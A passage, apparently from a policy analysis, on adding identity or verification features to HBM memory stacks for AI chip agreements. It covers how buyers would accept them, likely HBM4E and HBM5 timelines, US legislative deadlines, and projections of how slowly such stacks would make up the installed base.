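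Buyers accept much of this risk when they need the hardware. Chinese companies stockpiled millions of Samsung stacks without any published right to inspect the base dies. Civilian data centres would probably accept a reporting circuit with an open design and regular teardowns. Armed forces might not, and an agreement may have to let them rely on visits and serial numbers instead. A DRAM PUF would be easier to accept than a new circuit because it adds nothing to the stack.

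### How long it would take

New HBM generations arrive quickly, and makers finish much of the design before the standard is final. Micron announced volume shipments of HBM4 eleven months after JEDEC published the standard, and it expects to ramp up HBM4E in 2027. A foundry needs months to process the wafers, and stacking and customers' tests take more time. The first HBM4E base dies must therefore be close to final already, and any unplanned feature would almost certainly be left out of them.

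A later revision of a custom HBM4E die might include an identity circuit in 2028. HBM5 is the more natural target for a common standard. If makers kept introducing a new version every year, HBM5 would arrive in 2028 at the earliest, and 2029 seems a safer assumption. To meet that date, JEDEC's members would have to start work on the feature in 2027.

American law would be no faster. If Congress enacted Huizenga's version in December 2026, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to require the first security mechanisms. It would have until the end of 2028 to assess whether they needed improving, then up to two more years to require the improvements. Rehman expects very advanced AI before some of the bill's deadlines, and complains that they are too late. Commerce could, however, act before the deadlines.

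Older stacks would stay in use long after the first new ones shipped. Suppose every stack made from 2029 onwards has the feature, no stack breaks, and the count starts with those made in 2025:

| End of year | Share with the feature, constant output | Share with the feature, output growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | 38% |
| 2030 | 33% | 61% |
| 2031 | 43% | 75% |

Rapid growth reduces the old stacks' share of the total but does not remove any of them. The assumption that every maker adopts the feature in the same year is also optimistic, particularly for makers in China. An agreement signed in 2027 would at first have to rely on serial numbers, packaging records and inspections for practically every stack it covered, and would still have to do so for a large share of them into the 2030s.
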